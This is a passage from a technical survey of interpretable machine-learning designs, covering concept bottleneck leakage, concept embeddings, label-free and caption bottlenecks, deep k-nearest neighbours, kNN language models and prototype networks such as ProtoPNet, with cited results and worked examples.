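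Margeloiu and colleagues also used post-hoc maps to see which pixels affected each bird concept. Even with independent training, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This evidence is weaker, since they suspect that such maps work poorly for concept layers. But independent training does nothing to make the first network use pixels from the leg if the rest of the bird predicts the leg's colour.

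Sequential training can leak information through the concept scores, even though the first network is trained without the answers. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", using a set of handwritten digits from which they had removed every 4 and 5. The true value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Without leakage, it should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

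The scores leak because they measure how close an image comes to being a 4 or a 5. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, for instance, so its score for "is 4" tends to be higher, and the second network can learn from such differences. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries among the images, leaked in this way, and that the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

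Leaving room for a missing concept did not help. Mahinpei and colleagues used an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no facts, where the answer was "yes" if at least two were true. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. The first two facts alone allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but a joint model with only those two concepts reached 0.999, so its scores for them must also have carried information about the third. Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the model a spare, unlabelled number to leave room for the third fact, but the number did not reliably hold it and sometimes held information about the first two instead.

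Training the concepts to be uncorrelated fails because two numbers can be uncorrelated even when one determines the other, as with x and x² when x is distributed symmetrically around zero.

### Hard concepts and side channels

The obvious remedy is a hard bottleneck, which passes only "yes" or "no" to f. During training, f learns from the true concepts. For a new input, the model draws many yes-or-no lists according to the first network's probabilities and averages f's answers. In the example of fur and tail, f would have learned from the list "yes, yes" for both animals, so it could not have learned to compare 0.97 with 0.95. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirmed the effect on artificial data whose concepts contain nothing about the answer. Accuracy was high with soft scores but fell to about 50% with hard ones, as it should for such data.

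Hard bottlenecks usually lose accuracy, for which Havasi and colleagues see two causes. The first network predicts each concept separately, so it can't express that fur and scales exclude each other. And the list of concepts may be incomplete. Their remedy for the first cause is to predict the concepts one after another, with each prediction taking the earlier ones into account. They tested it on the birds:

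| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, concepts predicted one after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

In the fourth row, the model named the right species for 82.1% of the photographs but got the full list of concepts right for only one in a thousand. Koh and colleagues had used the same λ and reported that 3.1% of concept predictions were wrong, which amounts to three or four mistakes per bird. Their sequential model made about as many mistakes on average, but nearly half of the birds in the sequential row have no mistakes at all. Joint training therefore seems to have spread a few mistakes over almost every bird, as one would expect if the scores served a purpose besides predicting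 concepts.

The table doesn't compare soft and hard models on equal terms, because the hard models had a more flexible second stage and trained for 150 or 200 passes through the data, against 60 for the soft ones. These differences less easily explain the effect of corrections. When Havasi and colleagues supplied true concepts, the hard models improved, while the sequential and joint soft models soon got worse.

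For an incomplete list, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel, a set of unlabelled yes-or-no variables that the model learns for itself. This is a residual channel with a switch. A small extra network guesses the unlabelled variables from the named concepts alone, and anyone who wants an answer based only on the named concepts can use those guesses instead. The gap between the two modes also shows how much the named concepts leave out. They measure this as a completeness score,

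C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

which is the share of the available information about the answer that the concepts contain.

With the side channel on, the hard model matched the joint soft model's accuracy when some concept groups were missing. Koh and colleagues had worried that a side channel would make corrections useless, because it might carry the same information as the concept being corrected. Havasi and colleagues found corrections about as effective as with the full list of concepts, except on the bird data when the model had only one or two concept groups. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) nevertheless describes side channels as sacrificing both readability and the ability to correct concepts. Debot and Marra's later finding that models rely heavily on side channels partly supports this objection. How much the problem matters in practice depends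 largely on whether users check if the side channel is on.

Hard concepts can also leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about the digits. Ten such concepts can sort images into as many as 1,024 groups, and some groups will contain mostly odd digits. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) propose another remedy, which keeps the soft scores and trains the model to discard information irrelevant to the concept.

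### Concepts as vectors

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, went the other way and gave each concept more room. For every concept, the network computes two vectors from the input, c⁺ for the case where the concept is present and c⁻ for the case where it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

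ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

Each concept's vector has 16 numbers, so the 112 bird concepts become 1,792 numbers, and a linear last layer predicts the species from them. A person who knows that a concept is present sets p to 1, which replaces the mixture with c⁺. To train the model to respond to such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues randomly insert each concept's true value a quarter of the time.

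The vectors recovered the lost accuracy. In a test on photographs of celebrities, the answer depended on eight attributes, but only six were labelled. The model was about 5% more accurate than an ordinary network with no concepts. It also responded well to corrections, whereas a model with the same number of extra, unlabelled values hardly responded.

But a vector can hold more hidden information than a score can. In one of their artificial tasks, the model must decide whether two arrows point in broadly the same direction. Each arrow has one concept, which records the half of the plane it lies in. It follows from the geometry that someone who knew both concepts exactly could answer correctly at most 75% of the time. The concept embedding model beat models with single scores by up to 45 points, so its accuracy was about 95% even if those models did no better than chance, which is 50%. The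 accuracy above 75% must come from information that the two concepts don't cover.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report other results that fit this reading, though they interpret them more favourably. Birds of the same species have similar vectors for "has white wings". The model withstands a few wrong corrections, and they suggest this may be because the wrong vector still carries information about the answer. After the model was trained on a quarter of the bird concepts, its vectors predicted the other three quarters with 94.3% accuracy. They take this as a sign of rich, meaningful concepts, but it also means that the vector for one named property contains a good deal of information about other named properties, which is leakage by the definition used here.

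Correcting a concept by setting p to 1 does change the answer, usually for the better. But a reader can't tell from the probability for "white wings" what the last layer received.

### Concepts without human labels

Label-free bottlenecks avoid the cost of human labels by using two pretrained models. A language model, often given only the class names, proposes concepts such as "pointed crest" for a cardinal. CLIP, which turns images and phrases into vectors, then scores how well each image matches each phrase. These scores replace the human labels.

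The method scales well, but the scores are less trustworthy. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) object in *Caption Bottleneck Models* that the labels are often noisy and that the concept list reflects what the class names suggest more than what the images show.

There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. Suppose an image vector has 512 numbers and each concept score is its dot product with that concept's vector. If at least 512 of the concept vectors are linearly independent, the last layer can undo this step. A list of 512 random phrases would then work as well as an expert's list, provided the phrases' vectors were linearly independent.

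Shuffling the concept labels is therefore a good test of whether the names matter. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this test to image classification, where a model that depends on the labels' meaning should fall to chance accuracy (10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100). Hard bottlenecks scored at or near chance, but a label-free model was almost as accurate as with the true labels.

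A second test replaced each model's concept scores with the correct values. Accuracy rose for the hard models and fell sharply for the label-free one. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that the label-free model's accuracy did not come from what its concepts mean. They don't show this for every label-free design, and a shorter concept list or a sparser last layer would make it harder for a model to be accurate without relying on the meaning of its concepts.

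Cagliyan and colleagues' caption bottleneck replaces the list of concepts with captions. A pretrained multimodal model writes five captions for each image, and software deletes the names of classes and broader categories. A fine-tuned RoBERTa language model then classifies the image from each caption alone, and the system averages the logits over the five captions. A person can correct a caption by rewriting it. Cagliyan and colleagues report competitive accuracy on six image datasets, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

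To find out which phrases matter, the researchers delete a phrase and measure how far the logit for the correct class drops. This is a post-hoc test of an ordinary text classifier, so people can read the caption but not how the classifier reaches its decision. The test is sounder than most of its kind because RoBERTa's training data included some captions with missing words.

They call the design leakage-free by construction. That is true in the sense that no image features reach the classifier and training can't change the captions. But text can carry a lot of information besides what is visible in the image. A captioner that recognises a cardinal may mention a pointed crest because cardinals have one, even if a branch hides it in the photograph. Deleting the word "cardinal" doesn't remove this information, and the digit experiment showed that leakage can occur without joint training.

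### Text classifiers with concepts

Concepts are harder to list for text than for birds, since the evidence that a comment is insulting can take almost any form. Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models (CB-LLMs), a 2025 design, pair a layer of named concepts with an unlabelled side path. According to Gao and colleagues, adversarial training removes information about the concepts from the side path. This method trains a second network to predict the concepts from the side path, and trains the main model to make those predictions fail.

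If that works, a user who switches off a concept can expect it to stay off, because the side path holds no copy of it. This addresses Koh and colleagues' worry about side channels, although the side path can still carry other evidence about the answer.

In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) let the model learn its own concepts. They attach a small module to each of several layers of a pretrained language model. Each module turns every token's hidden state into a short list of concept activations, filters them with a learned gate, and combines those that remain into a summary of the text, which goes to the final classifier. The training loss discourages concepts that duplicate one another or respond to everything.

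The concepts are named after training. Software collects the phrases that most activate a concept, one language model proposes a name, and another checks it against the evidence. Ranjbar and colleagues treat the names as descriptions that may be wrong, which is sensible because nothing in training ties a concept to its name.

| Task | Result compared with other models |
|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | Close to ModernBERT, an ordinary language model |
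| Recognising fine-grained emotions | Less accurate than RoBERTa, especially on rare emotions |
| Sorting news by topic | Competitive with CB-LLM and another concept-based model |
| Filling in a missing verb | Worse than the same model without concepts |

Starting from a backbone already trained for the task and keeping it frozen closed much of the gap on emotions. The missing-verb task is the hardest for a bottleneck because a short list of concepts must distinguish among all the words in the model's vocabulary. Steerling-8B, which has a concept layer from pretraining onwards, has the same problem at every word.

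Ranjbar and colleagues also removed the concepts that most supported each prediction and compared the effect with removing the same number at random. On the missing-verb task, for example, the targeted removal had a much stronger effect. This shows that the classifier uses its concepts, but the comparison is easy to pass because the method picks concepts for their influence. The result would also be the same if every name were wrong. The CIFAR test, which shuffled the concept labels, is not possible here because the model never had concept labels, so the evidence for the names comes from checking them against the texts.

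## Deep k-nearest neighbours: comparing each layer with training examples

Deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) relies on training examples rather than named concepts, whose names can mislead. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) takes a trained image classifier and changes only how it reaches an answer. For each new image, the system finds the training images that the network represents most similarly and uses their labels to make the prediction.

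DkNN falls between the two approaches to explanation. As is typical of post-hoc methods, the network is not trained to support the comparison, but the neighbours determine the answer.

### From neighbours to a credibility score

The first step is to run every training image through the network and store the output of each layer, along with the image's label. A new image then passes through the same layers. At each layer λ, the system finds the k stored outputs that point in the most similar direction and collects their labels in a list, Ω_λ. For each candidate label j, it counts the neighbours in all layers that disagree:

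α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ : i ≠ j}|

The count means little until we know how much disagreement is normal. Papernot and McDaniel therefore hold out a calibration set of labelled images that the network did not train on, and compute the same count for each of them using its correct label. If A is the list of these counts, the score for label j is the share of them that are at least as high as the new image's:

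p_j(x) = |{a ∈ A : a ≥ α(x, j)}| / |A|

The system predicts the label with the highest score, and that score is the prediction's credibility. The prediction's confidence is one minus the second-highest score.

Suppose a network has three layers, k is 5, and the new image is a badly written 4. The neighbours here are invented:

| Layer | Labels of the five neighbours | Disagree with "4" | Disagree with "9" |
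|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 9, 9, 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 4, 9, 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **6** | **10** |

Suppose the calibration set has 20 images, of which three have counts of 6 or more and one has a count above 10. Then "4" scores 3/20 = 0.15, "9" scores 1/20 = 0.05, and every other digit scores 0. The system answers "4" with 95% confidence but only 15% credibility. Confidence is high because no other label has much support, and credibility is low because "4" has less support than a correct label normally does. The table also shows that the ambiguity is mainly in the first layer, which doesn't separate 4s from 9s, while the third layer mostly does.

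### Accuracy and unfamiliar images

Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and calibration sets of 750 or 850 images. The comparison with an ordinary network is unusually well controlled because the results in both columns come from the same trained weights.

| Images | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 90.6% | 90.9% |
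| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 93.4% | 93.6% |

So the neighbours cost almost no accuracy, though the system has to store and search every layer's outputs for the whole training set.

Credibility can fall to zero for an image unlike the training data, whereas an ordinary classifier has to divide all its probability among the labels it knows. A digit classifier therefore gives at least 10% to one of the ten digits even when the image shows a letter.

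| Training images | Test images | Network's top probability, average | DkNN credibility, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters | 33% | 6% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 31% | 9% |
| House numbers | Animals and objects | 52% | 15% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 33% | 18% |

The last two columns are on different scales, so the gap between them means little. Comparing credibility on unfamiliar and familiar images is more informative. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the system and measured an average credibility of 66% on ordinary handwritten digits, so 6% for letters is a large drop. Credibility is not the probability that an answer is right, however, and many correct answers have low credibility.

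Papernot and McDaniel also looked for test images where DkNN's prediction had high credibility but differed from the official label. Some turned out to be errors in the datasets, including a 4 labelled as a 9.

They then tried adversarial examples, images with small alterations designed to make a network fail. On handwritten digits, two types of alteration each reduced the plain network to 0.7% accuracy, but DkNN scored 94.4% on one and 16.8% on the other. Most of DkNN's wrong answers had low credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner later defeated the defence, and found that filtering out their altered images by credibility would significantly reduce accuracy on ordinary ones.

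### What a neighbour does and does not show

In one demonstration, Papernot and McDaniel used a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which earlier researchers had used in a study of racial bias. A standard classifier labelled it "basketball". The ten nearest training images from the basketball class showed seven black players and three white ones, often with a ball in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players on grass.

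The neighbours suggested that the ball mattered, but only the cropping tested this. On their own, the neighbours fit several explanations, including skin colour, white clothing and raised arms. They all came from the class the network had predicted, so they could not have shown that another class was just as close.

A neighbour is an example that the network represents in much the same way as the new input, but it didn't necessarily cause the prediction. Deleting one image from DkNN's store has a limited effect, because the next-nearest image replaces it in each layer. In the three-layer case, this can change a label's count by at most three. Retraining the network without that image, however, could change the weights and therefore every distance. A near neighbour may be redundant because the network learned the same thing from hundreds of similar images, while a distant image may have affected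 the prediction considerably.

In defining retrieval for their own language models, Madsen and colleagues require only that the model represents the retrieved training texts similarly to its output. They explicitly do not claim that those texts influenced the output.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show how much the training examples most similar to an input can differ from those that caused the model's output. They taught a language model invented facts, such as the value returned by a made-up function, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. For each question about a fact, they ranked the training documents by how close their final hidden states were to the question's. If N documents taught the fact, the score is the share of them that appear in the top N.

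Comparing hidden states found 10% of the right documents for the functions and 14% for a second task, about rules for sorting objects. When the training data also contained decoys, worded like the question but about an irrelevant function, the score was 0%. Simple word matching, which doesn't measure cause either, found 100% of the documents for the sorting rules because the questions and documents shared distinctive words. Methods that estimate influence from the model's gradients mostly did poorly until Yu and colleagues corrected them. The best corrected method found nearly all the documents for the functions and 55% for the rules.

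This is a harsh test of similarity, because it reduces a whole document to the hidden state at its last token. Comparing several layers, as DkNN does, might work better. Still, the result rules out treating the nearest example as the source of an answer without further evidence.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training examples on seven language models. Rankings based on gradients were almost uncorrelated with rankings based on text embeddings, which are vectors that separate models produce to represent a text's meaning. The study didn't test which ranking was right, but anyone who uses similarity instead of influence to save computation should expect a different list of examples.

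### Language models that look up similar contexts

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, used nearest neighbours to predict the next word. Their kNN-LM runs a trained language model once over a collection of text. At every position it stores the hidden state, kᵢ, and the next word, vᵢ.

To continue a new text x, the system computes the hidden state f(x) and finds the nearest stored states, 1,024 of them in the main experiments. Each one votes for the word that followed it, and closer states count for more:

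p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x))), summed over neighbours with vᵢ = y

Here d is the squared distance. The system then mixes these probabilities with the language model's own:

p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

On Wikipedia text, λ = 0.25 worked best. One test passage, about a New Zealand rugby team, stops just before the word "development". The language model alone gave that word a probability of 12.4%. The nearest stored context came from a sentence about the same team's captain and also continued with "development", so p_kNN was 99.8%. With λ = 0.25, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124, or about 34%.

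Because this design adds probabilities, not logits, a reader can calculate exactly how much of the final probability comes from stored text. Here it is about 73%. The rest comes from the ordinary model, which serves as a residual channel. The stored contexts cause their share of the output whether or not they particularly influenced the model's training.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured the benefit in perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct word. A perplexity of 16 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely words, so lower is better.

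| Model trained on | Stored text | Test text | Model alone | With stored text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | The same training text | Wikipedia | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Books | The same training text | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

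In the third row, the model that looked up three billion tokens did better than a model trained on them, which had a perplexity of 15.17. The result in the first row is more surprising, because the model had already trained on the text it was looking up. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a second model until it had memorised the whole training set. Mixing its predictions with the original model's improved perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the stored contexts on the same validation text.

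The method needs a lot of storage and is slow. The store for WikiText-103 has 103 million entries, and predicting a validation text of 250,000 tokens took about 25 minutes. *MLP Memory* (2025) gives the store's size as nearly 500 GB even for a small GPT-2 model, although the text itself takes up about half a gigabyte. Compression can greatly reduce the size. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, used it to fit 610 million tokens into 44 GB.

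### Better word prediction without better reasoning

Geng and colleagues added stored text to three language models with seven or eight billion parameters. These are the results for Llama-2-7B with a store of Wikipedia articles, news and reviews:

| Test | Model alone | With stored text |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 10.63 | 9.74 |
| Judging whether customer reviews are positive | 74.6 | 77.0 |
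| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 22.7 | 22.5 |
| Hard science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 41.8 | 38.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 30.7 | 32.1 |

The stored text helped with word prediction and some tasks that depend on recognising patterns, but generally not with reasoning. With the two newer models, most of the losses on reasoning were smaller than one point, so it is safer to conclude that the stored text did not improve reasoning than that it made reasoning much worse.

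The retrieved contexts make some of the failures easy to understand. In two cases, they fitted the sentence but had nothing to do with the question. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, one system answered "Asda" instead of "Tesco" because a stored passage had "Asda" after the words "supermarket giant". When asked to count eleven musical instruments, it retrieved contexts that continued with a number and answered 10.

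Poor retrieval explains only part of this. Geng and colleagues also built stores in which the correct answer was always among the neighbours. With these stores, perplexity on HotpotQA fell from 158 to 8, but the score rose only from 25.1 to 49.9. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose from 55.8% to 95.6%, so better retrieval would be worth having.

It is also unclear how much the individual neighbours matter. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that an approximate search generalises better than an exact one. Replacing the search with a matrix operation that fits in an accelerator's memory kept more than half of the improvement in perplexity. Part of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on finding the particular contexts that a reader would inspect.

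### Current work on retrieval

Khandelwal and colleagues found that stored contexts helped most with rare patterns, such as names and facts. *kNNProxy* (2026), which adapts the method to detecting machine-written text, cites later evidence that stored contexts help mainly with frequent words. Both may be true, since a common word such as "development" can follow an unusual passage. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) tests whether retrieval helps language models with the grammar of sentences that contain rare words.

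Other researchers use the stored contexts for explanation or try to reduce the storage and search time they require. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses a kNN-LM store to trace generated words back to parts of the text the model was given. *Angular Dispersion Accelerates k-Nearest Neighbors Machine Translation* (2025) studies faster lookup for translation systems, which use the same mixing formula. *MLP Memory* replaces the store with a small network trained to imitate the probabilities the search would have produced. This saves storage and search time but leaves no retrieved contexts for a person to read.

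## ProtoPNet: classifying birds by parts of training photographs

Deep k-nearest neighbours searches the whole training set for every new image. A prototype network stores a limited set of vectors and learns them together with its backbone, so training can shape the hidden states to suit the comparison. ProtoPNet, the best-known design of this kind, compares parts of a new image with parts of training photographs. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head resembles the head in one training photograph and the wing resembles the wing in another.

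### Prototypes of whole images

ProtoPNet's direct predecessor compared whole images. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, trained an encoder that compresses a handwritten digit from 784 pixels to a hidden state z of 40 numbers. Their network stores 15 prototypes of the same length. It computes the squared distance ‖z − pⱼ‖² from z to each prototype pⱼ, and a weighted sum of the 15 distances gives the logit for each digit. In the simplest version, each digit has one prototype and its logit is minus the distance to that prototype, so the network picks the digit with the nearest prototype.

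A decoder learns to reconstruct the digits from their hidden states, and it can draw the prototypes in the same way. The loss is the sum of four terms. The first two are the classification error and the reconstruction error. The third is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training image, which keeps the prototypes close enough to real digits for the decoder to draw them recognisably. The fourth is the average squared distance from each training image to the nearest prototype, which spreads the prototypes over the data.

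This network classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, and an ordinary network of similar design scored 99.23%. But *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes from natural images. The network also compares whole images, so it doesn't show which part of the picture mattered.

### From patches to a species

Chen and colleagues' ProtoPNet, which has no decoder, uses a backbone to turn a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a 7-by-7 grid, with a patch vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. For the 200 species in the CUB dataset, the network learns ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, each the same length as a patch vector.

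The network measures the squared distance d² between a prototype and each of the 49 patch vectors, and converts it into a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is exact. If ε is 0.0001, for example, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so the result measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the photograph. For each species, the last layer multiplies each prototype's score by a weight and adds up the products.

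Suppose the network has to choose between two sparrow species and has two prototypes for each. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. The distances in this example are invented.

| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity | Adds to "clay-coloured" | Adds to "Brewer's" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow's head | 0.02 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow's wing | 0.10 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0 |
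| Brewer's sparrow's head | 0.30 | 1.47 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Brewer's sparrow's wing | 0.05 | 3.04 | 0 | 3.04 |
| **Logit** | | | **6.33** | **4.51** |

The network assigns "clay-coloured sparrow" a probability of 86%. The wing looks more like a Brewer's sparrow's, so this classification depends on the head. Without the first prototype, the logits would be 2.40 for clay-coloured sparrow and 4.51 for Brewer's sparrow, and the probability of clay-coloured sparrow would fall to 11%. A reader can calculate this from the table because ProtoPNet's last layer receives only similarity scores.

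ProtoPNet learns from species labels alone and shows the reader each prototype only as a picture, without a part name such as "head" or "wing".

### Three stages of training

The first stage trains the backbone and the prototypes. The last layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other species. The loss is the usual classification error plus λ₁Clst + λ₂Sep, where

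Clst = average over images of the smallest d² to a prototype of the image's own species
Sep = −(average over images of the smallest d² to a prototype of any other species)

and the minimum runs over all patches of the image as well as over the prototypes. The cluster term gives every training photograph at least one patch that is close to a prototype of its species. The separation term pushes all its patches away from other species' prototypes. A prototype that matched plain blue sky would therefore be expensive, because photographs of many species contain sky.

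The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training image of the same species. The prototype is then exactly the hidden state of one patch in one photograph, so the photograph can illustrate it without a decoder.

Moving the prototypes could change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes move only a little, a correct prediction survives as long as its logit leads the runner-up's by at least

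2m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

where m is the number of prototypes per species and δ, between 0 and 1, limits the movement. The product inside the logarithm is always more than 2, so with ten prototypes per species the lead has to exceed 13.9. The sparrow example, with two per species, would need a lead above 2.77 and has only 1.82. The theorem protects confident predictions, then, and says little about close ones.

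The third stage trains only the last layer. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and species other than its own towards zero. This makes the model rely less on reasoning of the form "it is a cardinal because it doesn't look like a jay". The three stages can then be repeated.

To show a prototype, the software enlarges its 7-by-7 map of similarity scores to the size of the training photograph, then cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. It uses the same kind of map to mark the matching region in a new photograph.

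### Accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues trained ordinary networks with the same six backbones on the same cropped photographs, which makes these proper matched baselines.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
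| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Prototypes raised accuracy with the two VGG backbones and lowered it by up to 3.5 percentage points with the others. On a dataset of 196 car models, accuracy with and without prototypes differed by at most 3 points.

Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on the cropped birds to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong ordinary model. This comparison is less fair than the one in the table, because combining several networks usually helps ordinary networks too. The combined model still computes a plain sum, but the reader now has 30 prototypes per species to inspect.

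Single ProtoPNets also scored about four to six percentage points lower on full photographs than on cropped ones. On full photographs, three single networks scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, and the three combined scored 80.8%.

### Fewer prototypes, and purer ones

Using ten prototypes for every species produces many duplicates, partly because a feature such as a red throat may distinguish a group of species rather than one. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 papers on such networks. A common aim of these papers is to reduce the number of prototypes.

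ProtoPool keeps one shared pool of prototypes and learns which ones each species should use. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. The model checks whether a part is present at each fork until it reaches an answer, so a reader follows a series of checks instead of a long sum.

PIP-Net defines prototypes differently. At each position in the grid, a softmax turns the patch vector into one share per prototype, with the shares adding up to 1, which pushes each patch towards a single prototype. A prototype's score is its largest share at any position. Before learning the classes, the network is trained on pairs of altered copies of the same photograph to assign matching patches to the same prototype. This makes patches that look alike to a person more likely to share a prototype. PIP-Net has no projection step, and its software illustrates each prototype with the ten training patches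 that activate it most.

PIP-Net's last layer has no negative weights, and a photograph that matches no prototype should score close to zero for every class. The model can then reject the photograph instead of classifying it. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, could not reproduce this behaviour. Their PIP-Nets, trained on medical images, failed to reject about 65% of bird photographs.

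ProtoViT's backbone is a vision transformer, a network in which every image patch can use information from every other patch. Each prototype consists of up to four small patches. The model matches these to patches of the new image and adds up their cosine similarities to get a score between −4 and 4.

*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lists both accuracy on CUB and purity. Purity is the share of the patches that most activate a prototype that show the most common body part among them. Baniecki and Biecek trained the ProtoViT in the last row and did not measure its purity.

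| Model | Accuracy | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 0.44 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 0.13 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5% | 0.35 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 backbone | 82.0% | 0.63 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone | 84.3% | 0.84 |
| ProtoViT, CaiT backbone | 87.2% | – |

The accuracies are not a controlled comparison because the backbones differ. Michalski and colleagues also list the ProtoPNet figure under ResNet-50, but it is identical to Chen and colleagues' result with the smaller ResNet-34. The purity column is more informative. ProtoPool is more accurate than either PIP-Net, but the patches behind one of its prototypes mostly show different parts of the bird, so a reader who saw only one patch and took the prototype for "the wing" would be misled.

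### Whether the match looks like a match

A similarity score measures distance between hidden states, and nothing in ProtoPNet's loss makes that distance agree with human judgement. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Hoffmann and colleagues were the first to question the interpretability of these networks on such grounds, in 2021. They broke ProtoPNet with a simple adversarial example and with tampered training data. HIVE, a large user study published by Kim, Meister and colleagues in 2022, measured how far the models' similarity scores differ from human judgements and found a clear gap. In one of its examples, which Elhadri and colleagues reproduce, ProtoTree gives similarities between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that many people would call different.

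Even a convincing match doesn't show which property the network matched. It may rate two red throats as similar because of their colour, their shape or the texture of the feathers. Some later designs show several patches for each prototype, and one, LucidPPN, separates colour from the other visual properties. Elhadri and colleagues point out that readers still have to infer the concept themselves.

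Michalski and colleagues' method, YoursProtoP, lets users split a prototype that mixes different concepts. It starts from a trained PIP-Net. If one prototype responds to both heads and wings, for example, the user marks some of its patches as concept A and others as concept B. The system then copies the prototype and trains one copy on each group, keeping the rest of the feature network frozen.

They tested this with 54 people, 18 for each of three datasets. On the birds, participants judged 91.7% of the prototypes they saw to be inconsistent, and after splitting they rated 88.3% of the results as more consistent. An algorithm had picked the ten most suspicious prototypes in advance, so the 91.7% overstates how common inconsistency is among all the prototypes. Splitting those ten raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy at 84.3%. But in a test on computer-generated birds, accuracy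 fell as the number of splits grew.

So people can make the patches of each prototype agree better, with little downside if they change only a few prototypes. This doesn't establish that the model uses the property a person sees in those patches.

### A bird classifier with car parts for prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek made this last point by training ProtoViT on CUB and then replacing every prototype with the closest patch vector they could find in photographs of cars. Some further training recovered most of the lost accuracy. They also tried photographs of 13 bird species that are not in CUB.

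| Backbone | Prototypes from the training birds | Prototypes from other birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

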